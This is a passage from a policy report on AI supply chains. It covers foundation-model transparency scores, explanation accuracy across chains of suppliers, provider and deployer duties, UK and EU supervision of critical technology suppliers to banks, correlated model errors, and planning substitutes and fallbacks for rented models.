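The Act would have made little difference to the other disputes. It does not set a minimum notice period for retiring a model, stop a provider from requiring 30 days' storage, or oblige Anthropic to keep supplying a company such as Windsurf.

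### What model providers publish

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities publish the annual transparency index that the CMA cited in 2024. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading model. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

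The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Much of the fall may come from stricter questions, because 55 of them were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies became more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs published how much computing power and energy it used for training in its 2024 disclosures, but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. The items that matter most to customers vary widely:

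| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| A log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Rules for naming versions and retiring models | At most 7 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Evidence that its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat its ability tests | 2 |
| How far the training data overlap with the test questions | 0 |

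The last item affects how far a test score can be trusted. If a model was trained on the questions and answers in a medical exam, a high score on that exam is weak evidence of how well it will interpret a doctor's letter that was not in its training data.

A company can also earn a point on the index for very little. DeepSeek gets one for its change log, although it kept the same model name through ten releases. The index covers only public information, while the Act lets a provider send its documentation privately to the companies that build on its model, so a low score is not evidence that a company has broken the law. A low score does mean that a deployer can learn little without a contract or a right to ask for information.

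The scores in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) give only limited support to the idea that concentration causes secrecy. Developers that sell mainly to businesses are much more open than the rest, which suggests that customers who ask for information get more of it. But two of the lowest scorers, Midjourney and Mistral, are far smaller than Google or OpenAI. Wan and colleagues attribute most of the variation to each company's own choices. They suggest that the big American developers want to avoid a very low score but have no incentive to do much better. IBM and AI21 Labs may have one, since openness is one way to compete with companies whose models are stronger.

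Companies that signed the code of practice scored slightly higher than those that did not. This could mean the code works, or that companies that were already more open were more willing to sign it.

### Explanations that pass through several companies

Once the high-risk rules apply, a rejected applicant can ask the employer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The employer will probably have to rely on the vendor for this, and the vendor on its own suppliers.

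*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at the AIES conference on AI ethics, examined how accurate such explanations are when an AI product depends on other companies' services. Its example is a hiring tool that uses outside services to extract text from a CV and judge the candidate's quality. The tool's developer cannot probe those services as it could its own model, so it has to build its explanation from those its suppliers provide. Using mathematical proofs and experiments, the study found that explanations become less accurate as the supply chain gets longer and as more suppliers feed into it.

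For example, suppose a supplier's skills score makes up 60% of the hiring tool's result, and an interview score makes up the rest. The supplier explains that a gap in the applicant's employment accounted for 20% of the skills score, but for this applicant the true figure is 50%. The vendor multiplies 60% by 20% and tells the employer that the gap accounted for 12% of the result, when it really accounted for 30%. The applicant gets a wrong explanation even though the vendor and the employer both did their part correctly.

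Written agreements could improve this if they gave the vendor enough access to test the supplier's explanation, for instance by submitting the same CV with and without the gap. The vendor would then not have to trust the supplier's figure. This test is easy to run for one applicant with a rented language model, but the vendor would have to repeat each request many times because the answers may vary.

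Hopkins and colleagues also found that a base model's design limits what companies that build on it can achieve. When the base model met certain fairness standards, the products built on it had a different trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They point out that a downstream company may be unable to undo its supplier's choices and may have to change suppliers to get what it wants.

### Provider or deployer?

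The case for putting more duties on providers is strongest for faults that affect many customers. Suppose a model misreads the dosage in one doctor's letter in 2,000, and checking a letter costs €10. A clinic that checks 500 letters spends €5,000 and has only a 22% chance of finding an error. If 1,000 clinics do this, they spend €5 million in total, and most find nothing. A provider that checks 10,000 letters spends €100,000 and has a more than 99% chance of finding the fault.

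The provider does not know how a clinic's doctors write, or whether its nurses check the model's summaries against the original letters. Only the clinic can check this, and it would have less reason to do so if the provider were responsible for every mistake. Making providers liable for all uses would also encourage them to ban medical use, which would leave clinics with fewer suppliers.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyses a provider whose two customers adapt its model and compete to sell the resulting products. In its analysis, policies that strengthen competition on quality always benefit consumers, but they raise the provider's profits and lower those of its two customers. If information duties made products easier to compare, they might therefore reduce software vendors' profits and raise those of model providers. The analysis covers prices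 and quality, so it offers little help in deciding who should prevent or pay for harm.

The Act divides the work sensibly in principle, with providers documenting the model and deployers supervising its use. The arrangement is weakest for deployers that buy finished software, because they have duties but no right to information from the company that knows the model best. They depend on the vendor to ask that company the right questions and pass on the answers.

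The code already encourages signatories to consider publishing their documentation. A requirement to publish the part written for downstream providers would give a clinic that buys its software the same basic facts as a clinic that builds its own. This would add little work for providers, since they already have to write the documentation. They would also reveal few secrets, because any company that builds on the model, including a competitor, can already ask for it. Requiring providers to publish test results and incident reports would take a further change in the law, since the minimum documentation for downstream providers does not include them.

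## Financial supervisors and critical suppliers

A public authority can examine a model's developer on behalf of all its customers, so that each bank or its software vendor doesn't have to question the developer separately. Financial regulators in the UK and the EU have begun to examine suppliers this way, mainly cloud companies. A supplier has to answer a regulator even if it can ignore a small bank. The regulator can also see how many banks rely on the same supplier, which no single bank can.

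### How a supplier comes under supervision

In the UK, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Designation takes about six months, according to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*. The process usually starts when a financial regulator recommends a company. The Treasury then writes to the company, which has three months to respond. After designation, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise the company together.

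The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, gives a similar task to the three European authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. Financial firms must keep a register of their technology contracts, which helps the authorities find suppliers that many firms share.

| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three European authorities |
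| Main test | Could a failure threaten financial stability or confidence? | How much damage would a failure do, and how hard is the supplier to replace? |
| What the supplier must disclose | A yearly self-assessment to regulators; reports of major incidents to regulators and affected customers | Any information the lead authority requests; access for inspectors |
| Testing | The supplier tests whether its critical services would survive severe disruption | Selected financial firms run simulated attacks at least every three years, and their suppliers take part |
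| Powers | Demand information, make rules, give directions, censure the supplier publicly, restrict its services to financial firms | Recommend changes; fine a supplier that withholds information up to 1% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay |

If a supplier ignores the EU authorities' recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to suspend or stop using the service. A firm given such an order has to find a replacement, so this power protects the financial system better than the firm.

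DORA also requires that when a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract give the financial firm rights of access, inspection and audit, and that the firm have a plan for leaving the supplier. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard terms contain no comparable right to inspect, so an EU bank needs a negotiated contract to use their models for such work. The law helps the bank negotiate, because a supplier that refuses these rights cannot do that work for any financial firm the act covers.

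### Which companies are on the lists

| Date | Authority | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | EU | 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg and Tata Consultancy Services |
| 13 July 2026 | UK | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle |
| 17 November 2026 | UK | BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 |

The EU names come from National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*, and the date from Katten's *ESAs Publish List of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*. The first round of UK designations is in the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, and the second is in Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

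Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on any of these lists. Google and Microsoft develop models, but the lists name their cloud businesses. UK supervision covers only services that matter to the whole financial system, so designating AWS does not automatically bring Bedrock under supervision. If the regulators included Bedrock, they could ask AWS how it would keep the service running, but Anthropic would have no new duties, just as it has none under the Digital Markets Act.

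In an early 2026 report on AI in financial services, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate both AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). But the Treasury has so far designated cloud companies and suppliers of financial software, data and payment services. It expects the number of designated companies to stay small, though the law sets no limit.

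There may be good reasons to leave out the model developers for now. Many banks get their models through a cloud company that is already on the list, and a bank that can replace a model within days is less exposed than one whose payment records are on a cloud that has failed. But the regime has been slow before. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, began monitoring cloud providers in 2018 and concluded in 2021 that relying on a few suppliers could increase those risks (HM Treasury, 2024). The first designations came five years after that conclusion. If AI took as long, a model that banks started to depend on in 2026 would come under supervision in 2031.

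### How much financial firms rely on AI suppliers

In November 2026 the committee wrote that advances in AI were contributing to "deeper interconnections across the financial system through common technologies and providers" (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 had already listed reliance on a few AI service providers among the operational risks of AI in financial markets.

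The best UK figures come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports the latest results:

| Finding | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that come from outside suppliers | 17% (2022), 33% (2024) | 39% |
| The same, among the systems that matter most to the firm | 35% (2024) | 53% |
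| Firms that know their own AI systems in depth | | 77% |
| Firms that know their suppliers' AI systems in depth | | 24% |
| Firms that rely on suppliers' assurances and contracts | | 81% |

Firms rated only about 7% of their AI systems as highly important, so highly important systems from outside suppliers make up roughly 4% of the total (0.53 × 0.07). The survey's figures also overstate reliance on frontier providers because they cover every kind of AI, including fraud detectors from specialist companies. But 40% of firms already rate their dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern, and 63% expect to within one to three years.

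techUK, a trade body for technology companies, argues that British financial firms don't need to own their technology to be independent, provided they have capability, control and choice. The survey casts some doubt on the control. Asked about the hardest parts of governing AI, 54% of respondents chose applying their normal checks on models to those that came from a vendor.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that the top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers UK firms named, while the top three model providers accounted for only 44% of the model providers named. In an international survey in Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. At least 33% must therefore have used both OpenAI and Google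 (76 + 57 − 100 = 33), though many may have used them for different tasks. OpenAI was also the most popular supplier among the regulators surveyed, at 48%, and a regulator that uses the same model as its banks could miss the same things they miss.

### When many banks make the same mistake

Suppose 20 banks use AI to spot fraudulent payments, and each has a 2% chance in a given year of missing a new kind of scam. If the banks use unrelated models that fail independently, the chance that five or more miss the scam is about 1 in 26,000. If all 20 rely on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, there is a 2% chance that every bank misses it. Each bank's own risk is the same in both cases, as is the average number of banks that miss the scam, 0.4. A bank that looks only at its own risk therefore has no reason to avoid the popular model, but a regulator responsible for the whole financial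 system does.

*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) compares a sector that shares a few models to a monoculture. Similar models can also react the same way to the same news. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the Financial Policy Committee considered how AI agents at different firms might make markets more volatile by responding to similar information. If 20 agents read one bad report about a company and all sell its bonds within seconds, the price may fall far more than the report justifies.

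*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, tended to share more errors. But larger and more accurate models made very similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

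This figure comes from test questions and may differ for a bank's work. Some of the agreement may also come from errors in the tests, because two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question appear to share a mistake. The finding still weakens the case for the common safeguard of having a second model check the first one's answers.

Suppose a bank uses a model to sort 10,000 complaints by type, and the model gets 500 wrong. A second model sorts the same complaints, and staff look at any on which the two disagree. An error gets through only if both models make the same mistake.

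| How the second model behaves | Complaints both get wrong | Errors that nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on 5% of complaints, unrelated to the first model's errors; same wrong type a third of the time | 25 | About 8 |
| Wrong on 40% of the complaints the first got wrong; same wrong type 60% of the time | 200 | 120 |

The 5% and 40% figures are invented. With related errors, the check still catches 380 of the 500 mistakes, but it misses about 14 times as many as the bank would expect if it assumed the models erred independently. A checking model from the same supplier could do even worse, because both models may have learned from the same data and a faulty update might affect both. The bank can estimate the overlap by having staff sort a few hundred past complaints and counting how often both models made the same mistake.

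A second supplier therefore protects a bank better against losing access than against errors. If one company switches off its model, the other company's model usually keeps working, but if one good model misinterprets a complaint, another may well do the same.

### Choosing a substitute in advance

A bank that expects to need a substitute model can rank the candidates by task in advance. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a way to do this with public test results. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, but the paper sets out a research method and does not describe how the bank chooses its models.

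The method starts with 452 public tests and 288 models. It links each test to kinds of work, such as analysing data, and links those to 38 areas of banking. It then treats each test as a series of matches in which the model with the higher score wins. A test counts for more if it still separates the best models, if many models have taken it and if recent models are still taking it. Hudson scores each of these three factors from 0 to 1 and multiplies the scores, so a test that scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.054.

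The models' ratings change after each match, as chess players' ratings do. Every model starts at 1,500. If two models with equal ratings meet on a test with a weight of 0.5, the winner gains 32 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 8 points and the loser drops 8. If the same model wins again, it gains slightly less, because its higher rating made a win more likely. After 20 rounds of all the matches, Hudson rescales the ratings so that the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10. A model that scores 60 is in roughly the top sixth.

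In Hudson's scheme, the score for loans and deposits is the average of two kinds of work, judging quality and checking compliance with standards. Suppose a bank that uses a model to review loan files finds these invented scores:

| Model | Judging quality | Checking compliance | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, from provider A | 70 | 68 | 69 | |
| Provider A's older model | 69 | 67 | 68 | −1 |
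| Provider B's best model | 69 | 65 | 67 | −2 |
| Provider C's best model | 72 | 56 | 64 | −5 |

Provider A's older model is the closest match, but it would be no help if the bank lost all access to provider A. Hudson therefore looks for the best model from a different provider. Here that is provider B's, with a loss of 2 points. Hudson also warns that averages can hide weaknesses. Provider C's model looks tolerable on average but is 12 points worse at checking compliance, which may matter most in a loan file.

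A 2-point loss is also close to the method's noise, since established models' scores can move by almost that much when Hudson adds new data. The ratings reflect which model won each test but not by how much, so they can't show how many more mistakes the substitute would make. There are also few public tests of financial and compliance work, and some of the results come from the companies that built the models. Hudson recommends using the ranking only to draw up a shortlist.

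The bank can then measure the loss on its own work. Suppose it runs 1,000 past loan files through both models, and the current model gets 30 wrong while provider B's gets 42 wrong. At 500 files a day, a 19-day interruption, as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in 2026, would affect 9,500 files and cause about 114 extra mistakes. If each costs £50 to correct, the switch costs £5,700. The bank can compare this with the cost of reviewing the files by hand or keeping the second model ready. This assumes that staff find the mistakes, and any they miss could lead to bad loans.

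Hudson notes that a bank must usually complete its security, legal and data checks before it can test a model on internal data, which is one reason to shortlist models from public results first.

### When there is no good substitute

Shelby sorts AI uses by how important they are and how easily the firm could do without them. Some have a ready substitute, others can fall back on a slower process such as staff or fixed rules, and a few have no fallback. Important uses with no fallback are the most dangerous, and Shelby wants boards to know about every one.

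If a bank's customer service assistant fails, its call centre can usually take over. But the bank may be tempted to cut call centre staff once the assistant works well. If it keeps 50 of 200 staff and the assistant normally handles three quarters of the calls, an outage leaves the remaining staff with four times their usual load. Shelby argues that a fallback that exists only on paper does not count, and that firms should test their fallbacks by using them.

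In another of Shelby's examples, a bank replaces the fixed rules that flag suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then deletes the rules. Deleting them leaves the bank with no fallback for a model it could previously have replaced, and reviewers who looked only at the model's accuracy would probably not notice.

### Why finance, and what the bank still has to do

One bank's failure can spread, because banks owe one another large sums every day and customers who see one fail may withdraw their money from other banks. Governments have therefore long supervised banks closely. The same regulators could supervise the banks' suppliers too, because they already had experts, powers to demand information and rules on outsourcing. A software fault can harm patients at many hospitals, but one hospital's failure is less likely to cause others to fail. Few other sectors have a regulator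 that knows which suppliers each organisation uses.

The nearest equivalent elsewhere is cybersecurity law. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents, whoever their customers are. The directive does not create a supervisor that looks at a supplier from the point of view of hospitals or insurers.

Supervision also costs money. The UK regulators are asking for views until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing critical suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). A sector without a well-funded regulator would have to create one or give the work to an existing body that knows less about the suppliers.

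Even in finance, banks keep most of their duties. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that firms must still investigate their suppliers, manage the risks and plan for interruptions. Designating a supplier as critical does not mean regulators endorse it. UK supervision covers only the resilience of the supplier's services, so the bank remains responsible for checking whether a model reads loan files correctly.

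A drop in quality like Claude Code's in the spring of 2026 might therefore not count as an incident, because the service kept running. Shelby describes a credit model that is "continuously available and continuously wrong" and proposes that firms set a limit on errors as well as on downtime. For example, a bank could test its loan model on a set of files each week, and treat the model as having failed and switch to the substitute if it gets more than 5% of them wrong. Shelby admits that this is much harder with a rented model, whose version may change without notice.

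Designating a model developer would help most with failures that many customers share. If designated under the UK rules, Anthropic or OpenAI would have to report major incidents to regulators and the affected banks, and test whether their service could survive a severe disruption. But the UK regulators could not have overruled the American order that took Fable 5 off the market. They could only have checked beforehand that British banks could manage without it.
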